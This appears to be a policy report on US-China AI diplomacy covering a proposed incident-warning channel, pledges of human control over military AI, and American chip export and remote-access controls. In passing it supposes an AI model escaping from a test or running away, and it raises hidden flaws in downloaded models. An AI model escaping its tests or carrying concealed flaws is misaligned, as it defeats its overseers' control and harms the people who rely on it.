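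Beijing might also prefer to say nothing. Suppose that if Washington traced the model to China without a warning, there would be a 20% chance that it mistook the accident for an attack and retaliated, doing China 100 units of harm. If the chance that Washington traces the model is q, the expected harm from silence is 20q. A warning cuts the chance of mistaken retaliation to 5%, but it confirms where the model came from and gives away technical secrets worth 3 units. The expected harm from a warning is therefore 5 + 3, or 8, so silence is better for China whenever q is below 40%.

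With these invented numbers, governments would use the channel to report accidents that the other side was fairly likely to trace, but would leave many others unreported. A firm duty to report could change this. If both governments treated a concealed accident as suspicious, the risk of retaliation after discovery might rise to 40%. The expected harm from silence would then be 40q, where q is the chance of discovery, and a government would do better to stay silent only if q were below 20%. The drawback is that Washington would also be more likely to retaliate against a government that had hidden nothing and failed to report an accident only because its own company never told it.

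The two governments could settle much of this in a short agreement. It could name the offices on duty, list the kinds of incident to report, require an acknowledgement within an hour and schedule regular test messages. A few broad severity categories might work better than a precise score, since a government with a reason to play down its accident can't make an exact figure believable. None of this would limit either country's AI development, so competition doesn't easily explain the lack of published detail. Officials may not have finished, or they may want to keep the details secret for security reasons.

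### Trade officials in charge

Security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva, but in 2026 Bessent proposed the channel, negotiated with He Lifeng and explained the dialogue to the public. China made a similar change, with its foreign ministry announcing the talks in May and its commerce ministry reporting on the New York exchange in September.

Including AI in the trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who led the Geneva delegations, so they can settle questions that a department head would have to refer to superiors. They also meet often, and both countries already care about the trade agenda. The trade negotiators had reached their eighth round by September 2026 and had strong reasons to hold a ninth, whereas AI talks that depended on a separate invitation stopped for more than two years after Geneva.

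But finance and trade ministries are not the obvious places to judge why a model escaped from a test. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts. The Treasury can borrow experts from other agencies, as trade negotiators do when they discuss farming or medicines. Public accounts of the New York talks don't show whether it did.

Another risk is that AI safety becomes something to bargain with. Washington left chip controls out of its September proposal, but it could not separate the two subjects, because the same people negotiate both. Bessent leads talks meant to reassure China about AI while his department helps write the chip rules. Beijing could offer progress on the incident channel in return for a looser chip rule, or delay the channel when it dislikes a new rule.

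Some bargaining of this kind might be acceptable if it produced a safer arrangement than either government would otherwise choose. But a warning system has to work when relations are bad. A warning about a runaway model is useless if it arrives after one government has already retaliated, whereas negotiators can delay a tariff cut by three months with little harm.

A trade dispute would be a good test of whether the channel has become independent of the negotiations that created it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the presidents are expected to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce collapsed and officials still answered test messages the following week, that would be better evidence of a shared interest in avoiding accidents than another friendly summit. If officials stopped answering when the trade talks stopped, it would suggest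 at least one government had been treating the warnings as a concession.

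## Military AI and human control of weapons

The two governments have come closest to limiting their own use of AI in their talks on weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in other military decisions too. Neither understanding includes a way to check that the other side is keeping it.

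### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It then refers more vaguely to the need to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary included a similar statement on nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before.

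The United States has said little about what changed during the long negotiations over the sentence on nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan confirmed that there had been no such agreement at Woodside in 2023. A reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a similar text in Seoul and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing.

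The Seoul text came from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of conferences begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed it in September 2024. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. This may partly explain why China could accept the Lima sentence but not the Seoul text.

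The difference matters because a leader might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. A government could replace officers like Petrov with an AI system that assesses warnings and recommends a response. It could still truthfully say that a human controlled the decision, even if that human had no time to question the system's assessment.

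The United States gave up nothing in Lima, since its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised, in the broader terms used in Seoul, to keep a human "in the loop". China gave up a little more, because it had made no earlier public commitment, but there was no sign that it had been planning to automate a launch. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and called the statement a basic principle to build on. He also said he had no assurance that Trump would carry it forward.

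Neither government can check whether the other is complying. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show what software runs in a command bunker. Both countries keep their command systems secret because an enemy who understood them could try to disable them. An inspector who saw an officer at every console still would not know whether the officer was free to disregard the computer, and the government could change the software after the inspector left.

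### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, using the administration's term "SI" for AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
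- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version is much stricter than the others. Taken literally, it would cover the guns on American and Chinese warships that can find and fire at incoming missiles without anyone's approval. Navies have used such guns for decades because a sailor might not react in time. The presidents are unlikely to have meant to ban them, so the narrower versions, about "major" actions, are probably closer to what they discussed. But Bessent did not say what makes an action major.

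China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. Its account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". This is a proposal, not an agreement, and it doesn't mention weapons. Xi had used almost the same words in July at a civilian AI conference. The account does report one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it could easily have reported another.

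The presidents also missed an easy chance to repeat the 2024 Lima statement. They met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three issued a joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It reaffirms that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but doesn't mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the text sets no date for the dialogue and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. Putin would have had to accept any sentence on AI, so the omission doesn't show that Trump or Xi had abandoned the Lima statement. Repeating it would have shown that it still held after a change of American president.

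A week later, a reporter mentioned the Shenzhen meeting at a briefing by China's Ministry of National Defense and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. According to the ministry's *Transcript of the November 2026 Regular Press Conference* (2026), spokesperson Chen Xi replied, without mentioning AI, that the two militaries were in regular contact and that China was willing to help carry out what the presidents had agreed.

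Bessent probably didn't invent the understanding. Xi says publicly that he favours human control, and Beijing could have embarrassed Bessent by denying the claim. But little suggests that the two sides negotiated it carefully. Bessent listed no military agreement among his aims in his speech the week before the summit, as reported in Phoenix TV's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Super Intelligence" in Talks with China at Shenzhen APEC* (2026). The two governments had published nearly identical sentences on their AI dialogue in September, but the only source for the military understanding is an interview with a finance minister. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

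### What it means for a human to be involved

Military planners distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can stop it. A human may also only order the operation and be answerable for the result, without seeing the individual attacks.

Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones to destroy mobile missile launchers along a coast. The drones' software recognises launchers by their shape and heat. It finds 40 possible targets within two minutes, but one is a fuel truck in a civilian convoy.

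| Human role | What happens to the truck | What happens if the enemy jams the radio link |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | An operator sees a picture and must approve the attack | The drone cannot attack |
| On the loop | The drone attacks unless a supervisor cancels in time | The drone attacks, unless its designers made it wait for contact |
| Responsible only | The drone attacks; investigators may question the commander later | The drone attacks |

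All three arrangements satisfy the last of Bessent's versions, because a human launched the operation. Only the first arrangement clearly satisfies the strictest version. Under the second arrangement, it is debatable whether a supervisor who does not press a button has been "involved" in a decision.

The labels are also a poor guide to how well the human can judge. An operator who has to approve all 40 attacks in two minutes has three seconds for each and will probably trust the software. Five supervisors with 15 seconds per attack might catch the fuel truck more often, even though they are only on the loop. A useful agreement would therefore need to cover the number of targets per person, the time allowed and what the weapon does when it loses contact.

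Jamming gives both militaries a reason to move toward the more autonomous weapons lower in the table. A drone that needs human approval to strike is useless once the enemy cuts its link, so a commander who expects jamming will want one that can finish its mission alone. In such a war, a promise to keep a human in the loop would handicap a military far more than a promise to keep a human responsible, which would hardly restrict it.

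In late November 2026, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, used language closest to the last row. Xinhua reported his view that AI and unmanned systems could either keep the peace or worsen conflicts, depending on whether humans use and govern them responsibly. Any government can agree with that view without changing its weapons.

### What the two militaries are building

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for aircraft. In January 2026, the Pentagon told the armed forces in a new strategy to become "AI-first". One of the strategy's priority projects was to develop AI agents that help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

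China publishes no comparable figure, so outsiders rely more on what it chooses to display. Its September 2025 military parade in Beijing included uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. At the November 2026 briefing, the defence ministry said that the air force would bring more than 60 pieces of equipment to an air show in Zhuhai in December, with a section devoted to "unmanned combat". Asked about an Australian report that China's military gap with the United States was the narrowest on record, Chen said that China never engages in an arms race with any country.

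Neither the spending nor the displays show that either country is removing humans from decisions to attack. Many "unmanned" aircraft have a pilot on the ground, and the American total includes remotely operated aircraft. But both countries are buying the hardware that would make attacks without human approval possible, and a software update could allow an aircraft that now requires approval to attack without it. This makes it hard for either country to be much reassured by the other's current practice.

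### Summits and votes

Both governments endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the Seoul summit the following year, the United States endorsed the text and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, both declined to sign a non-binding document that affirmed, among other things, that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

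Nine months before Shenzhen, neither government would endorse a principle weaker than the one Bessent later described. Washington may object more to large international gatherings than to the principle, which would fit its vote against the UN's scientific panel that same month. This explains China's refusal less well, because China usually likes such gatherings. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the text, or seen no reason to accept limits that the United States was refusing.

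The United States has also moved from supporting to opposing General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. It voted for the first one in December 2023, while China abstained. In late 2025, the United States voted against a later resolution, and China did not. These resolutions encouraged discussion but did not ban any weapons, so China's votes committed it to little. The American change is more informative because it put the United States on the same side as Russia and North Korea and against most of its allies.

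### Whether the promises cost anything

No government has visibly given up a weapon because of the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding, and existing policies suggest that governments could honor both without doing so. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of certain systems, but it didn't require a person to approve each shot. China has told UN negotiators that it wants to ban a narrow class of autonomous weapons. One criterion was that the weapon can't be stopped once it starts, which would exclude a drone with a working recall button.

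Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both promises are best read as restatements of existing policy. China's wording in Lima was new, so it is slightly more informative than the American wording.

Even so, a promise that nobody can check may be useful. Jervis thought restraint was easier when a rival's cheating would do little harm, and this applies well to nuclear weapons. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger of an accident, but it would gain nothing by automating its own, because its submarines could still retaliate on a president's order. Each side can therefore keep humans in charge without trusting the other. A public statement makes it less likely that either will automate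 because it wrongly believes the other already has.

A promise can also matter inside a government. Leaders rarely want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, but a military that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be tempted by automatic retaliation. An officer in Beijing who opposed such a system could now cite Xi's promise.

The argument is much weaker for drones. A navy that waits for human approval before each attack could lose a battle to one that doesn't, so both sides have a reason to cheat, and each knows the other does. Restraint would then depend on trust or inspection, and the Shenzhen understanding provides neither.

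An unverified promise of human control could even make an accident more dangerous. Suppose a software error causes a Chinese drone to sink an American ship. If American officials believe that China always has a human approve such attacks, they will conclude that someone in Beijing wanted the ship sunk. Without the promise, they might have considered a malfunction first.

The two militaries could reduce this danger by telling each other, in general terms, which kinds of weapon can fire without approval. They already have a model for such talks in their yearly review of encounters at sea and in the air. While the presidents were in Shenzhen, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai and went over the past year's record under their code for these encounters, according to China's Ministry of National Defense. Nobody has announced a similar review for AI.

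## American restrictions on chips, computing and Chinese models

American chip controls have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, while neither government has visibly given up anything for its promises about military AI. The controls are therefore better evidence of Washington's priorities than most of its statements. But they are hard to interpret, because since the start of 2025 the Trump administration has blocked and then allowed sales of one chip to China, allowed sales of a much better chip, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

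### How a chip rule works

Under US chip rules, companies need a licence to export chips above a performance threshold to certain countries or customers. BIS mainly uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

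Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for chip exports to customers in China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, matters a great deal when running a finished model. If a chip reaches either limit, BIS refuses the licence by default. The table applies the limits to four chips, using approximate figures from the manufacturers' specifications.

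| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for customers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The TPP limit is barely above the MI325X's, which BIS gives as an example of a chip that qualifies. Officials probably chose limits to fit the products they were willing to sell, rather than working out how much computing power would be dangerous.

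### Four rounds of tightening under Biden

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered powerful chips that could exchange data quickly with other chips. US officials said China could use such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by replacing the test of connection speed with limits on processing performance, including performance relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed slowly enough to stay under the new limits but had fast memory.

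In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need and on more chipmaking equipment. Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the worldwide licensing scheme that never fully took effect, would also have controlled exports of the weights of some advanced American models. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories check their customers more carefully. A few months earlier, parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another customer had been found in a Huawei AI processor.

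Much of this tightening was a response to how the chip industry had adapted to the previous rule. That doesn't show whether the original aim was defensive or aggressive, since a government with either aim would want to close gaps in its rules.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell and orders it had already placed. In July, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from the sales.

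Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had made the H20 sales part of a trade deal on magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had restricted. He also argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The magnets better explain the timing, because the H20 was just as powerful in April as in July, and the argument about dependence would have applied equally well in April.

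Trading H20 sales for magnets is hard to reconcile with the claim that every chip control is purely a security measure. Either Washington accepted a security risk in return for magnets, or the H20 ban had been unnecessary. Defenders of the controls could fairly argue that magnets matter to security too, because fighter jets and missiles contain them. But that means Washington will trade one kind of security for another, which gives Beijing a reason to restrict magnet exports further.

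### Selling the H200, with conditions

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20. BIS issued a rule to allow this on 13 January 2026. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

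BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that it doesn't rent computing power to someone the United States has blacklisted.
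- The buyer can't be a military user or put the chips to a military use.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

The volume cap limits exports to China to a proportion of American sales. If Nvidia sells two million H200s in the United States, it can apply to send up to a million to China. A government worried about a particular Chinese weapon would have little reason to tie the limit to American sales. The cap makes much more sense as a way to keep the United States ahead, which is close to BIS's stated aim of ensuring that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed America's.

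The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips on their way to China must now stop in the United States for testing, where they incur a 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is a legally safer way to take a share of the sales than a direct charge on exports. The revenue gives the government a second reason to approve sales, though it doesn't show that the security conditions are insincere.

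### How many chips Washington approved, and how many arrived

For months, the public knew little about the chip export licences. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By 11 May 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Beijing, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%.

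The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together almost a third of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, adds that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS may not have ignored the Pentagon in every case. But the two departments at least disagreed about how dangerous these companies were, and BIS did not require buyers to have no connection to the military.

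The H200 has the same processing speed as the older H100, but more and faster memory. If smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and those made up about a third of the country's computing power, the total was equivalent to about two million H100s. Delivering every chip that BIS approved would have increased that total by more than 40%.

Very few H200 chips reached China at first. In July, Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In late August, Nvidia still expected no revenue from selling data-centre chips in China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping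 US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then, the main obstacle was Beijing's limits on imports.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Hong Kong counts as part of China under American export rules, so those chips should have needed licences. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the sales yet, or may have sold the chips through server makers in other countries. The estimate of 600,000 could also be too high.

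On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she didn't explain why. The US government had issued new restrictions the day before, but they mainly concerned data centres outside China, so they don't obviously explain the halt.

The administration's approval of nearly 880,000 chips, whether or not they arrived, shows that it was not determined to deny China advanced computing. But its refusal to sell the B200 and its cap on sales of older chips show that it wasn't willing to let China catch up either.

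### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can still use them in data centres abroad. If a Malaysian firm legally buys B200 chips and installs them near Kuala Lumpur, engineers in Beijing can train a model on them over the internet without any chip entering China. Republican congressman Michael Lawler told the House that controls on physical exports did not apply to this kind of access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

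The January rule treated Chinese companies' own operations abroad more strictly than their operations in China. BIS would review exports of H200 chips to Alibaba in Shanghai case by case, but would presume denial for the same chips going to an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, two weeks after the Beijing summit, the administration issued further guidance on how the controls applied to Chinese companies abroad. Neither the rule nor the guidance settled how the controls applied to Chinese customers renting chips from foreign owners.

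The interim rule of 16 November restricts remote access to GPUs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips.

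BIS adds together data centres that share a workload, so a company can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among small sites. An existing data centre may also need a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future supplies.

The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers file regular reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes another exemption, for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The owner of a Chinese video app can therefore rent American chips to recommend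 videos, but would need a licence to train a large language model on the same chips.

The same document formally abolished most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, including a control, never enforced, on exporting the weights of the most advanced American models. BIS removed this control while tightening the rules for Chinese companies that rent American chips. This suggests that the administration worries much more about what China can build than about what American companies might sell it, perhaps because those companies already keep their best weights secret.

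The controls depend on what the exporter knows, so they also depend on how honestly data centres identify their customers. A Chinese lab could rent computing power through a newly created company in a third country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes BIS as requiring "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership. These checks will catch careless customers more easily than those determined to hide who owns them.

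### What the Megaspeed inquiry has found so far

The case that put the most pressure on the administration concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported by Tang, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal inquiry.

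Singapore is examining whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported from the country. Johnson mentions reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion, but that figure is not the value of any diverted chips. By late November, none of the three governments had published a count of diverted chips.

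If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers for remote use, it was doing something many people believed was legal. Diverting the chips to China without a licence would have broken rules that had existed for years. The November rule deals mostly with renting. It helps against diversion chiefly by giving BIS a chance to examine buyers in Singapore and Malaysia before the chips leave.

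Washington had known about the suspected diversion for two years and already had the power to punish it, which is one reason to doubt that the November rule was only a response to Megaspeed. But the case did make the administration look slow. Bessent publicly said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. When reporters asked Trump about the dispute, he suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

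### Congress and Chinese models

Many members of Congress want stricter and more permanent controls. The House has passed Lawler's bill, which would put remote access under export control law, so that a future administration could not drop the restriction by changing a regulation. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, requiring the Commerce Department to track chips after sale, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

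These proposals would also make the controls less useful in negotiations, because a president can promise to approve H200 licences next month only if Congress can't block them. People who think Washington shouldn't trade security for magnets see that as a reason to pass the bills, but it would also give Beijing reason to expect less from talks with the president.

Some politicians also want to restrict the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. In 2025, the US Navy, NASA and several states barred their staff from using DeepSeek on official devices. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called for broader restrictions in a report, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that have adopted Chinese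 models with downloadable weights. They recommend keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives.

A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers without sending any data to China, so the usual worry about foreign apps doesn't fully apply. The model could still have hidden flaws or write less secure code in some circumstances, and the chairs warn that removing such models later would take years. But American companies chose them because they were cheap, good and easy to adapt. A ban on using them in government work would have a real cost, so it would be more informative than the report, whose recommendations are so far not binding.

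### Whether the controls follow diplomacy

If diplomacy drives the controls, Washington should loosen them around successful talks and tighten them when relations are poor. The table pairs the main changes with a meeting of the presidents or a round of trade talks held around the same time. It includes a September 2025 rule that wasn't specific to chips, in which BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of.

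| Date | American action | Effect | Nearby diplomatic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter | Biden and Xi meet in Bali five weeks later |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds | Tighter | Woodside summit four weeks later |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-speed memory | Tighter | Lima meeting two weeks earlier |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule and checks by chip factories | Tighter | Lima meeting two months earlier |
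| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Trade talks in Geneva about four weeks later |
| July 2025 | Promise to license the H20 | Looser | Trade talks in London five weeks earlier |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries | Tighter | Trade talks in Madrid two weeks earlier |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the subsidiaries rule | Looser | Trump and Xi meet in Busan under two weeks earlier |
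| December 2025 | Announcement of H200 sales | Looser | Busan meeting under six weeks earlier |
| January 2026 | Rule allowing H200 licences | Looser | Busan meeting eleven weeks earlier |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies abroad | Tighter | Beijing summit two weeks earlier |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Tighter | Shenzhen meeting three days later |

Each time the United States loosened its restrictions, it did so in the weeks after talks between Trump or his negotiators and the Chinese. In two cases, the evidence for a connection goes beyond timing. Lutnick linked the H20 sales to magnets, and both governments suspended export rules after Busan. The connection is less clear for the H200, because Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months and Trump might have allowed them without any summit.

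Tightening doesn't follow the same pattern. Four of the eight cases came shortly before talks and four came after. The dates alone are weak evidence of a link to the talks. About half the days in 2026 fall within a month of one of the three Trump-Xi meetings, so a rule issued on a random day would have about an even chance of looking connected to a summit. The Washington summit in September produced no published change to the chip rules. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) describes the short extension of the trade truce as putting off technology restrictions until the next round of negotiations.

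Domestic politics explains some of the tightening better than Chinese actions do. Biden's officials issued two large rules in January 2025 because they were about to leave office, not because of anything China had just done. The November 2026 rule came soon after Republican losses in the midterm elections and during the argument over Megaspeed. Four days before its release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

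But the administration had been working on the rule to close the gap long before that argument. In the summer, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might show the rule to industry as early as September, the month of Xi's visit to Washington. A likely explanation is that concern for the relationship with China helped delay the rule until criticism at home made further delay too embarrassing. Trump's remark about Lutnick supports this, although Trump was guessing at Lutnick's reasons.

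The way Washington issued the rule also suggests a struggle inside the government. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although BIS normally writes its own rules. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that he had never seen this happen before.

Another possibility is that Washington wanted a new restriction that the president could offer to relax in Shenzhen. Nobody had announced such a bargain by early December. The rule took legal effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The next day Bessent ruled out further restrictions but did not offer to remove any, telling CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

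Chinese officials also seem to attribute the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration, according to economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, cited in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). This would explain why Xi welcomed Trump so warmly two days after the rule came out. Flattering Trump would be more useful if Beijing saw him as the person most likely to restrain his officials than if it thought he had decided to hold China back himself.

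### Narrow security measure or containment

American officials describe the controls as limited. In April 2023, Sullivan called them "tailored measures" and rejected China's description of them as a technology blockade. When it announced the remote access rule, BIS (2026) likewise said that it wanted the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security.

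Some details of the restrictions support the view that the United States is not trying to damage the Chinese economy as much as possible. Chinese companies can apply for the H200, and the remote access rule lets them rent a few hundred advanced chips without their supplier needing a licence. They can rent more for recommendation systems, which are commercially valuable but of less military concern.

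China's government sees the security argument as a pretext. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries and interfering in its trade with other countries. The commerce ministry called the remote access rule a departure from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The AI passages in the September texts did not mention chips, so that complaint seems to rest on the general spirit of the summits.

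American documents contain better evidence for Beijing's account than its own spokesmen usually cite. Three weeks before the first controls, Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. BIS justified the January 2026 rule as necessary to maintain America's "technological superiority". It also wrote in the November rule that the restrictions would make it harder for companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models. Those companies include civilian labs with no military customers as well as arms manufacturers.

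The usual American answer is that civilian and military AI can't be separated, and that the Chinese state could require a private company to hand over its models. This is a serious argument, and it means officials could have purely defensive reasons for restricting a civilian lab. But it also means the controls can't be narrow in their effects. If every advanced model is a potential weapon, protecting national security requires holding back China's best AI companies, which will see this as containment whatever the motive.

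The licences are consistent with an administration that wants to stay ahead, make money from older products and keep its trade talks going, and whose officials differ on which aim matters most. An administration following a strict security policy would not have approved 272,000 chips for four companies on the Pentagon's list, and one following a strict policy of containment would not have approved 880,000 for China as a whole.

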